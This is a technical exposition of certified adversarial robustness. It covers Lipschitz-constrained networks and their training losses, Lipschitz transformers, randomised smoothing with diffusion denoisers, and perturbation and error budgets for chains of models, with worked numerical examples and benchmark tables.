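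According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found an update of this kind for convolution filters. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel filter, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and may reverse its sign. LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

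### Why training must also enlarge the margin

A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not limit which decisions a classifier can make. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, note that dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any decision. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 photographs with randomly assigned labels, which it could only memorise. But its margins may be tiny. For a 1-Lipschitz network, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2, and certifying a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41.

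No training method can make every margin large. If two images with different predicted labels are a distance d apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than d, or some point between them would have both labels. Lai and colleagues give a statistical version of this argument. A small Lipschitz constant limits how flexibly a network can fit its data, so the network cannot reach large margins on every example even if the loss rewards them, and the loss has to determine which examples get the available margin.

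Most classifiers train on cross-entropy. For two classes, this loss is log(1 + e^(−τM)), where M is the margin in favour of the correct class and τ is a temperature setting that multiplies the scores before the loss. A 1-Lipschitz network, unlike an unconstrained one, cannot freely enlarge its scores, so the choice of τ matters much more. With τ = 1, the loss gradient at a margin of 0.5 is 76% as large as at the decision boundary. With τ = 20, it is only 0.01% as large. A large τ therefore concentrates training on examples that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong, which favours accuracy, while a small τ increases the average margin even if that causes some errors. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to leaving τ at 1. After tuning it, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network.

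Other losses set a target for the margin. The hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − M), is zero once an example is certified at radius ε. A related method subtracts a fixed offset from the correct class's score during training, so that score has to exceed the others by more than the offset. GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is the best rival's score plus √2·L·ε. If the true class still has the highest score, the example is certified at radius ε, so ordinary training for accuracy becomes training for certified accuracy.

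Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss reduces the weight of examples that already have large margins. On CIFAR-100, it raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284. On ImageNet, changing only the loss raised certified robust accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6% and accuracy on unaltered images from 47.3% to 47.8%.

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) chooses the Lipschitz constant automatically. After each pass through the data, it compares the network's confidence with its accuracy, then tightens the constraint if the network is overconfident and relaxes it if the network is underconfident. In one experiment, networks trained with a constant of about 32 were well calibrated and much more accurate than 1-Lipschitz networks. Training with L = 32 and τ = 1 is equivalent to training with L = 1 and τ = 32, so this result doesn't mean that a constant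 of 1 is too restrictive in itself. Rescaling the scores after training can also correct the confidence, but it doesn't enlarge any certified radius.

### How much accuracy these networks give up

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report for networks trained without artificially generated images. Cayley and BRONet (Lai and colleagues) use orthogonal parameterisations. AOL and SLL use layers that become nearly orthogonal during training, and LiResNet is trained with a penalty on estimates of its layers' Lipschitz constants.

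| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL Large (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
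| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

Between 2021 and 2026, certified robust accuracy at 36/255 rose by about 12 percentage points and ordinary accuracy by about 10. AOL still has the best result at 108/255, but it misclassifies 28% of unaltered images. Making LipNeXt four times larger improved its ordinary accuracy but reduced its certified accuracy at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images let them scale further.

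An ordinary image classifier reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the largest LipNeXt in the table loses about 10 points in exchange for its certificates. The loss is larger on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters reaches about 76% accuracy. The LipNeXt models, with 2 billion parameters each, reach 57.0% (41.2% certified at radius 36/255) and 41.0% (22.4% certified at radius 1).

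LipNeXt's lead on ImageNet also depends on the radius. At radius 1, its certified accuracy is 8 points above LiResNet's. At 36/255, a BRONet with 86 million parameters, trained with additional generated images, reaches 40.7%. That is only half a point below a LipNeXt more than 20 times its size that was trained without them. Still, LipNeXt improves with size. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less and stopped helping at about 64 layers.

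The later *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines the approach with randomness, using a randomised network whose average scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. It reports 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 44.3% certified at radius 0.75, a larger radius than any in the table. As of October, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the two leading approaches for l2 changes.

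### Penalising the plain product

Kuang and colleagues question whether such elaborate layers are necessary. They let the network's weights vary freely, add the plain product bound to the training loss as a penalty, and adjust the penalty's coefficient until the bound meets a target. If the bound is 20% above the target, for example, the coefficient rises by 20%.

Their activation replaces each number x with the pair (cos x, sin x). The slopes of the two outputs are −sin x and cos x, whose squares always add up to 1, so the activation preserves the length of every small change and no neuron can be dead. It also makes biases unnecessary, since

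sin(x + b) = sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x.

The earlier network sin(x) + sin(x + π) always returns zero but has a product bound of 2. In the new form, the weights on cos x and sin x are both zero, so the bound is zero too. The network also learns a scale for each neuron, which replaces the search for good rescalings after training.

Kuang and colleagues compared this method with Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL on the MNIST handwritten digits, using ten limits on the Lipschitz constant from 10 to 100. The method had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. The results depended on the activation function. With ReLU, the method's loss was about 11 times CPL's at the limit of 10, but it beat all four alternatives at 100. The practical difference was small, because every method scored between 98.05% and 98.79% on test images at every limit.

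The advantage was clearer for autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Kuang and colleagues limited each autoencoder to a Lipschitz constant of 1 in a distance measure it learned during training. At all five compression levels, the sine-cosine network's error on the training images was 12–24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other constrained networks, including one with MaxMin, did about as well as the linear method or worse. These results show that the plain product can be a good training constraint, but they come from small networks on an easy dataset, and low training loss does not guarantee high certified accuracy.

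### Transformers with a finite constant

Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so a constrained transformer needs substitutes for several of its parts. LipsFormer, a 2023 design, compares tokens by the angle between their vectors instead of their dot product. As Brau and colleagues describe, it also replaces layer normalisation with a version that only subtracts the mean, and it scales down each residual block's output. But LipsFormer does not limit the weight matrices during training, so its bound can still become enormous.

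Newhouse and colleagues do limit them. With N layers, the weighted average in each of their residual blocks is

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

which has a constant of at most 1 if the block does. A chain of 50 such layers keeps a bound of 1, compared with 2⁵⁰ for the usual sum. They also divide the dot products in attention by the vector length d instead of by √d. Two vectors whose entries have a root-mean-square size of 1 can have a dot product as large as d, so this keeps the result between −1 and 1. Attention is then 1-Lipschitz in their norm, as long as the token vectors stay within that size.

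These guarantees require weight matrices with a norm of at most 1, which made the models too weak. With larger weights, both the blocks' constants and the token vectors can grow from layer to layer, and the bound becomes exponential in depth again. The table shows some of Newhouse and colleagues' models with 145 million parameters:

| Limit on each weight matrix | Composed bound | Next-token accuracy | Training tokens |
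|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (ordinary model) | No finite bound | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

Matching the ordinary model also took four times as much training text. When the model was still 3 points behind, its bound was 10¹¹⁰, which is already vacuous.

Small models did much better. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare's text had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and a lower loss than a published baseline twice as deep, although Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. It is not yet known whether a large language model can have both a useful bound and competitive accuracy. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers more useful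 for stabilising training than for certification.

### Chaining 1-Lipschitz modules

Two 1-Lipschitz modules in sequence have a joint constant of at most 1 if both use the same norm for the values passed between them. The same bound holds for ten such modules, whereas ten modules with a constant of 3 each have a product bound of 59,049. If the last module is a classifier with margin M, the whole chain has a certified radius of M/√2 at its original input. A developer can replace any earlier module with another 1-Lipschitz one and only has to recompute the margin.

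But the final margin must still be large, and earlier modules can make that impossible by shrinking distances. If each module halves all distances, two inputs that start 2 apart are about 0.002 apart after ten modules. If the classifier gives them different labels, the certified radii computed from its margins can total at most 0.002. The original inputs may tolerate much larger changes, but a joint bound of 1 is too loose to certify them.

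Rescaling a module doesn't solve the problem either. If a module has Lipschitz constant 50, dividing its outputs by 50 makes it 1-Lipschitz, but the next module then receives differences that are 50 times smaller. To produce the same decisions, the next module must either magnify those differences by 50, which violates its own Lipschitz constraint, or operate with margins 50 times smaller.

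## Certificates from added noise, and how they combine

Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, certifies a classifier without examining its weights. The size of the noise and the outcome of the vote determine the certified radius, however many layers or models come after the noise.

### Voting over noisy copies

Take any classifier f, and add to each number in the input x an independent random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return for these noisy inputs. Let p₊ be the probability of that class and p₋ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class for every input within an l2 distance of

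R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₊) − Φ⁻¹(p₋)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p₊ = 0.99 and p₋ = 0.01, the certified radius is 1.16.

The proof bounds the worst case over all possible f. Moving the input by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r. Among all classifiers with the same p₊ at x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement. Its probability of returning the leading class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₊) − r/σ). By the same argument, a rival's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₋) + r/σ). These two bounds are equal when r = R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these two probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same probabilities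 at x would have a different majority vote.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof that resembles the margin certificate. For any f, applying Φ⁻¹ to a smoothed score produces a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ. The gap between two transformed scores can therefore shrink by at most 2r/σ, which gives the same R.

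*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing's bounds are the same for every architecture. Smoothing can therefore certify a ResNet50 or a transformer, for which the product bound is vacuous or infinite. But the certificate applies only to the vote g, so if a developer certifies g and then deploys f without noise, f has no guarantee.

### The price of the vote

Nobody can compute p₊ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

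1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p₊ that has at most a 0.001 chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

For the runner-up, they use 1 minus the lower bound on p₊, a simplification that *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes as standard. The radius becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(p₊), which is always valid but can be smaller than the radius from the full formula. If the leading class has probability 0.6 and the runner-up 0.1, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the simplified one 0.25σ.

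The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, this shows only that p₊ is at least 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2σ.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction without certification took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by moving an input almost to the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. The certificate still holds, because it covers the class that g would return with unlimited samples.

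Noise also reduces accuracy, because the classifier has to recognise the image through it. For a 224-by-224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an l2 length of about 194, more than 150 times the radius of 1.16 in the example. A larger σ allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments, the noise level that worked best for certifying radius 0.5 gave 67% ordinary accuracy, while the best level for radius 3 gave 44%.

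### A denoiser before an ordinary classifier

Any stage that reads only the noisy input counts as part of f. Such a stage is called post-processing in differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about its input. A developer can therefore put a denoiser with any Lipschitz constant between the noise and an ordinary classifier without changing the radius formula.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. These models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, so they learn to estimate the noise in an image. The certifier finds the step whose noise level matches σ, estimates all the noise in one pass and subtracts it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the classifier then receives

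x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise),

where both noise terms are on a scale with standard deviation 1. Estimation errors can make the result unlike the images on which the classifier trained. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the classifier on noise chosen to mislead it. The table gives certified robust accuracy on ImageNet at several l2 radii:

| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
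| Classifier trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on misleading noise | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so each figure in the last row has a standard error of four to five percentage points. The gain over the original work is still large. The best deterministic Lipschitz network reaches 22.4% at radius 1, though it needs only one run and its guarantee does not depend on sampling. A radius of 2 covers a one-step change to every value in an image, like the change that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon.

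The same reasoning covers a chain of ten models, as long as only the first reads the noisy input and the vote happens at the end. The whole chain must run on every noisy copy. Depth can reduce the radius by making errors more common. If each of the ten stages has an independent 5% chance of spoiling a copy, p₊ falls to about 0.60 and the simplified formula gives a radius of 0.25σ.

### Reading the input again with fresh noise

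Sometimes a later stage needs to return to the original input, for example to examine a region that an earlier stage selected. This is not post-processing, and the guarantee fails if the later stage sees the input without noise. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, add fresh noise each time a stage reads the input. If the stages use noise levels σ₁ to σₖ and the vote is over runs of the whole chain, the radius formula holds with σ replaced by

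σ_eff = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₖ²).

Two stages with σ = 0.5 each have an effective noise level of 0.354. With p₊ = 0.99 and p₋ = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.82, compared with 1.16 for one stage. The reduction makes sense because averaging two independent noisy copies gives noise of exactly 0.354. Letting the second stage adapt to the first stage's output does not reduce the radius further.

With k equally noisy stages, the radius shrinks by a factor of √k if the vote stays the same. Ten stages would reduce it from 1.16 to 0.37. Raising the noise at every stage from 0.5 to 1.58 would keep σ_eff at 0.5.

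The proof uses differential privacy. Suppose an observer knows that the input is one of two points a distance r apart and tries to tell which from the output. A computation has privacy level μ if the observer's task is at least as hard as telling whether a normal variable with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ from a single draw. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input gives μ = r/σ, and later processing can't make the two points easier to tell apart.

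Two successive computations with levels μ₁ and μ₂ have a combined level of √(μ₁² + μ₂²), even if the second depends on the output of the first. The squares add because the noise draws are independent. If we divide each noisy copy by its own σ, moving the input by r shifts the pair by r/σ₁ along one axis and r/σ₂ along a perpendicular one. For k stages, the combined level is r/σ_eff, the same as for a single stage with noise σ_eff. The earlier bounds on how far p₊ can fall and p₋ can rise apply with σ_eff in place of σ.

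A stage may also transform the input before adding noise. If the transformation has Lipschitz constant L, the stage's privacy level is L·r/σ, the same as if noise of scale σ/L were added directly to the input.

### The penalty for l-infinity changes

Gaussian smoothing certifies an l2 ball. If an attacker can change each of d numbers by up to r, the total change can have an l2 length of √d·r, so the certified l-infinity radius is the l2 radius divided by √d. For a 224-by-224 colour image, √d is 388. The l2 radius of 1.16 becomes an l-infinity radius of 0.003, which is less than one pixel step of 1/255. Certifying a change of 8/255 to every value requires an l2 radius of 12.2. Even with p₊ = 0.99, that takes σ = 5.2, when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

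Lyu and colleagues cite three papers that prove the √d dependence is unavoidable for a large family of other noise distributions.

Their own system reduces the penalty by ignoring parts of the image. In the first stage, a network takes a noisy copy of the image and gives each pixel value a weight between 0 and 1. The second stage multiplies the original image by these weights and adds fresh noise, and the classifier takes a weighted average of the two noisy images. Suppose the weights are 1 for a quarter of the values and 0 for the rest. An l-infinity change can then move the weighted image only half as far in l2 as it could move the original, so the second stage needs only half as much noise for the same guarantee. This doesn't help against l2 changes, because an attacker could concentrate the entire change in the values that remain.

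On ImageNet, the method raised certified robust accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% at an l-infinity radius of 0.001, and from 21.7% to 23.1% at 0.005. The first radius is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. The gain was much larger when the relevant part of the image was small. When the task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open in photographs of faces, certified accuracy at radius 0.004 rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. Certifying a small image took 26 seconds instead of 12.

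### Guiding a diffusion model with the original image

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same composition rule to a long sequence of denoising steps. The system starts from pure noise instead of a noisy copy of the input. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean image and the system shifts that prediction slightly towards the input. The usual noise of the diffusion process hides part of what this shift reveals about the input.

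Every such shift uses some of a fixed privacy budget. The amount depends on the noise at that step, which can itself depend on earlier steps, so the system tracks spending separately for each pixel. When the next shift would exceed the budget, it stops consulting the original. All later steps are post-processing, and the radius formula for a single stage with noise σ applies to the whole sequence. (The proof requires a starting budget of 1/σ² per pixel, but the printed algorithm starts with 1/σ. For σ above 1, a program that followed it literally could overspend and issue false certificates.)

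Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested this on 250 ImageNet photographs and counted those that the system classified correctly with a certified radius above zero. At σ = 1.5, the share was 38.4% with one-pass denoising and 46.8% with guided denoising and five votes per noisy sample. At σ = 1.0, one-pass denoising was slightly better, at 62.0% against 60.4%. Much of the improvement at σ = 1.5 seems to come from the extra votes, since DensePure, an earlier unguided method, reached 45.6% with five votes, three images fewer than the guided system. These counts do not show how many images the guided system can certify at larger radii.

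### Smoothing each stage separately

A developer may instead want each model in a chain to have its own certificate. Suppose a model produces a score between 0 and 1, and its smoothed version passes the average score over noisy copies of the input to the next model. Salman and colleagues prove that this average has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, and *GREAT Score* (2023) uses the same bound. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives a bound half as large, 1/(√(2π)·σ), or about 0.40/σ. The smaller bound is exact for a model whose score jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary.

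The product rule applies again to a chain of such models. With σ = 0.25, the smaller bound is 1.6 per stage, so the product for ten stages that each pass on one score is about 107. The larger bound would give about 110,000. A stage that passes on K scores needs a larger bound, because these bounds apply to each score separately and the vector of scores could change up to √K times as fast as the bound for a single score allows.

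Reducing a smoothed model to one Lipschitz constant also loses information. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, p₊ = 0.99 and p₋ = 0.01, the smaller constant gives a certified radius of 0.61 instead of 1.16. A smoothed score cannot change quickly when it is close to 0 or 1, but the constant has to allow for its steepest slope, which occurs at 1/2.

The next model also receives only an estimate of the average score. With 10,000 copies, a standard confidence bound places the estimate within about 0.02 of the true average with probability 0.999. That model's certificate must tolerate this error as well as any change an attacker causes.

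The number of model runs needed for sampling depends on how the stages fit together. If each stage processes 10,000 noisy copies and then passes one result to the next, two stages need 20,000 runs. But if the second stage's vote covers noisy copies of the system's original input, the first stage has to repeat its own 10,000-copy vote for each of them, which takes 100 million runs of the first model.

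*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses the arrangement that takes less computation, in which one smoothed model sets the noise level for each input and a second smoothed model classifies the input at that level. The classifier's certificate is valid only where the noise level stays the same, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. Sun and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

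The adaptive choice widens the range of radii a system can certify, but it does not beat the best fixed noise level at every radius. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned adaptive system certified 48.0% of images at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. An off-the-shelf system with σ fixed at 0.5 certified 52.4% at radius 1 but none at radius 2, because its radius can't exceed 1.6 with 10,000 copies.

### Adding up failure probabilities

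Each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false because the estimate of p₊ from the sampled copies may be too favourable. Suppose a pipeline relies on ten certificates, each with a failure probability of at most 0.001. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of these bounds, 0.01, so all ten hold with probability at least 0.99.

This rule, the union bound, doesn't require the failures to be independent. Sun and colleagues point out that it holds even if two certifications use correlated noise. Assuming independence would barely improve the bound here, because 0.999¹⁰ is 0.99004.

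To keep the total failure probability at 0.001, a certifier can limit each of the ten certificates to 0.0001. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this method, the Bonferroni correction, to bound the probabilities of several classes at once. When all 10,000 copies agree, the stricter limit reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.20σ to 3.11σ.

The correction matters more when a system makes thousands of decisions about one input, as in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses the Holm correction, which tests the strongest results first and relaxes the limit as they pass. This made little difference in most of the paper's experiments, but a difference of up to 2% in some. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) describes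 the Holm correction as strictly better than Bonferroni.

Researchers usually publish accuracy figures without correcting the failure probability for the number of test images. If a certifier processes 50,000 images at a failure probability of 0.001 each, the expected number of false certificates can be as high as 50. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their results "approximate" certified accuracy. If a certifier can try one input up to 100 times and keep the largest radius, the union bound on the failure probability for that input also rises, from 0.001 to 0.1.

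## A perturbation budget for a chain of models

Many systems chain models that different teams trained separately. One model might clean up an image, another reduce it to a short vector, and a third classify the vector. If each model passes numbers to the next, the product rule for layers also applies to whole models. The pipeline's perturbation budget is the largest change to its input that provably leaves every decision in the pipeline unchanged. The product alone isn't enough to calculate this budget, which depends on how much change each model tolerates and how much earlier models may have magnified the change it receives.

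### Deriving the budget

Each stage i has a gain gᵢ, a proved upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and a margin mᵢ, the size of input change that its decision provably tolerates. For a classifier, this margin is the certified radius at the vector it receives, not the gap between its top two scores.

Suppose the system's input changes by a distance r. Stage 1 receives a change of r, stage 2 receives at most g₁r, and stage 3 at most g₁g₂r. No decision changes if every stage receives less than its margin:

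r · (g₁ ⋯ gᵢ₋₁) < mᵢ for every stage i.

Dividing by the gains and keeping the strictest condition gives the budget:

B = min over i of mᵢ / (g₁ ⋯ gᵢ₋₁).

For stage 1 the product is empty and equals 1. The last stage's gain does not appear, because no later stage receives its output.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) states this formula for systems built around language models. Each gain has to hold only for inputs closer together than mᵢ, so a developer can use a local Lipschitz bound. The margin mᵢ is then the smaller of the change the decision tolerates and the radius within which the bound holds. If a decision tolerates a change of 0.9 but the gain is valid only within 0.3, mᵢ is 0.3. If a stage makes no decision and has a global gain, its margin is infinite. If a stage has gain 0, for example because it passes on only a label that stays the same, Koomullil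 drops all later terms from the minimum.

For the formula to hold, a stage's decision only has to stay the same in a ball of radius mᵢ around the vector that the unaltered input produces, which is how Koomullil later explains the condition. Read literally, Koomullil's definition is stricter and requires the same decision for every pair of inputs closer together than mᵢ. On a continuous input space, that would force the stage to make the same decision everywhere, because a series of small steps connects any two inputs. Since the ball is centered on the vector from one particular input, the budget applies only to that input. A developer can reuse global gains but has to recompute the margins for every new input.

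The proof assistant Lean has checked the result for two stages. Koomullil labels the formula for B and the version for any number of stages as "specified", meaning the paper states them precisely but has no Lean proof yet. The missing step is a short induction that repeats the two-stage argument, so there is little reason to doubt the formula. The gains and margins are less certain, because Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from them.

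### A three-stage example

Suppose three stages have margins of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and the first two have gains of 2 and 3.

| Stage | Margin | Product of earlier gains | Margin divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.2 |

Stage 3 limits the budget to 0.2 despite having the largest margin. An input change of 0.19 can grow to 0.38 at stage 2 and 1.14 at stage 3, which is just within that stage's margin.

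No budget above 0.2 is valid for every chain with these numbers. If stage 1 doubles a single number, stage 2 triples the result, and stage 3's threshold is 1.2 away from stage 2's output, an input change slightly above 0.2 can cross the threshold.

If stage 3 has a gain of 2 and we add a fourth stage with a margin of 1.2, the new term is 1.2/12, so the budget falls to 0.1. Larger margins at the first three stages would not raise it.

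Analysing models together can recover some of the loss. Suppose stage 1 multiplies one coordinate by 2 and another by 0.5, and stage 2 multiplies the same coordinates by 0.75 and 3. Their separate gains are 2 and 3, but together they multiply both coordinates by 1.5. Replacing the product of 6 with this joint gain raises stage 3's term from 0.2 to 0.8. In the three-stage chain, the budget rises only to 0.5, because stage 2's term now limits it. A smaller joint gain would not raise it further, but a larger margin at stage 2 or a smaller gain at stage 1 would. In the four-stage chain, the same replacement raises the budget from 0.1 to 0.4.

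Joint analysis usually requires access to both models' weights. A developer who receives only a gain and a margin from each supplier has to use the product of the gains.

A fault or an attacker may also alter a value partway through the chain, and then only the gains of the stages after that point matter. In the three-stage chain, a change at stage 2's input must stay below 1.0 for stage 2 and below 1.2/3 = 0.4 for stage 3, so the limit is 0.4. *FLOWFORGE* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such a product of gains to bound how errors spread in a system that predicts fluid flow in stages, and cites the bound as a reason to use few stages.

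If a stage can read the values that any earlier stage wrote, the product of the stages' gains is a valid bound only if each gain also covers the older values that remain available to later stages. Suppose stage 2 ignores stage 1, while stage 3 copies stage 1's output. If stage 2's gain counts only what stage 2 writes, that gain is 0 and so is the product, yet stage 3 still passes on the whole change in stage 1's output.

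### Models that are themselves inaccurate

The budget compares the outputs of the same pipeline on two inputs. It doesn't show how far the pipeline's output is from the correct one, because each model may be wrong even on an unaltered input.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, derive a bound on this error. Let Fₖ be the exact function for stage k and F̂ₖ the trained model that approximates it. The model is wrong by at most εₖ on any input, and the exact function has Lipschitz constant at most Lₖ. If the exact chain would pass x to stage k and the real chain passes x̂, the triangle inequality gives

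‖F̂ₖ(x̂) − Fₖ(x)‖ ≤ ‖F̂ₖ(x̂) − Fₖ(x̂)‖ + ‖Fₖ(x̂) − Fₖ(x)‖.

The first term on the right is the model's own error, and the second is the error it received, magnified by at most Lₖ. Writing eₖ for the total error after stage k, this becomes

eₖ ≤ εₖ + Lₖeₖ₋₁.

Both chains start from the same input, so e₀ = 0. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives e₂ ≤ ε₂ + L₂ε₁, then e₃ ≤ ε₃ + L₃ε₂ + L₃L₂ε₁, and in general

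eₙ ≤ sum over k of εₖ · (Lₖ₊₁ ⋯ Lₙ).

The bound multiplies each model's error by the Lipschitz constants of only the stages after it. For five stages with errors of 0.01 each, the bound is 0.31 if every constant is 2, 0.05 if every constant is 1, and 0.019 if every constant is 0.5. With constants of 2, stage 1 alone contributes 0.16 of the 0.31. With ten stages, the three bounds are about 10.2, 0.1 and 0.02.

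A stage that computes its function exactly adds no error, although it can magnify errors from earlier stages. If every stage is exact, the bound is zero whatever the constants are. Rocha and colleagues use this to explain why models that are accurate on a single reasoning step can fail on long sequences of steps. They point out that an error of 0.0001 may be invisible after one step but not after twenty. If each constant is 2, the bound after twenty steps is about 105.

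This derivation uses the Lipschitz constant of the exact function, which is often unknown. A certifier can instead compare the trained model's outputs at x̂ and x, then add the model's error at x. This version uses the trained model's Lipschitz constant, which the earlier methods can bound. *Neural Barriers* (2026), a paper on safety-critical control, similarly bounds the error from evaluating an approximate function at an estimated state. If the estimate is within q of the true state, the total error is at most the function's Lipschitz constant times q, plus the function's own error. The estimate is within q only with a stated probability, so the final bound holds with the same probability.

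A valid εₖ is harder to obtain, because it must bound the worst error, and an average error on test data does not. Rocha and colleagues trained a ten-unit network on samples of x² between −1 and 4 and found errors of up to 0.270 within that range. Outside that range, the network's output continues in straight lines while x² keeps curving, so the error grows without limit and no finite εₖ covers every input. A certifier therefore has to choose a region for each εₖ and show that errors from earlier stages cannot push any value out of it.

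The same recursion can combine model error with a change to the input by starting from e₀ = r instead of zero. In the three-stage chain, suppose the constants 2 and 3 also hold for the exact functions, and the first two models are each wrong by up to 0.1. Their combined error at the input to stage 3 can reach 0.1 · 3 + 0.1 = 0.4. That uses a third of stage 3's margin, so the budget falls from 0.2 to 0.8/6, or about 0.13. If the input change is below that limit, stage 3 makes the same decision as it would if the exact functions had processed the unaltered input.

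This calculation makes sense only when each stage has a correct output, such as the vehicle's true position for a stage that estimates position. A learned embedding, a vector that represents an image or text, usually has no correct value, so εₖ has no clear meaning for it. The perturbation budget still applies because it only compares the model's outputs on the original and perturbed inputs.

### Interfaces that measure distance differently

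Separately built models may come with certificates in different norms. An l2 bound on one model's output is also a valid l-infinity bound. Converting an l-infinity bound to l2 multiplies it by the square root of the number of values, the same factor as in randomised smoothing. For a 224-by-224 colour image, this factor is about 388.

Suppose stage 1 in the example cleans up images of that size and its gain of 2 limits the change in any single output value. The figures for the later stages use l2 instead. Converting stage 1's gain to l2 raises it to 776 and reduces the budget from 0.2 to about 0.0005.

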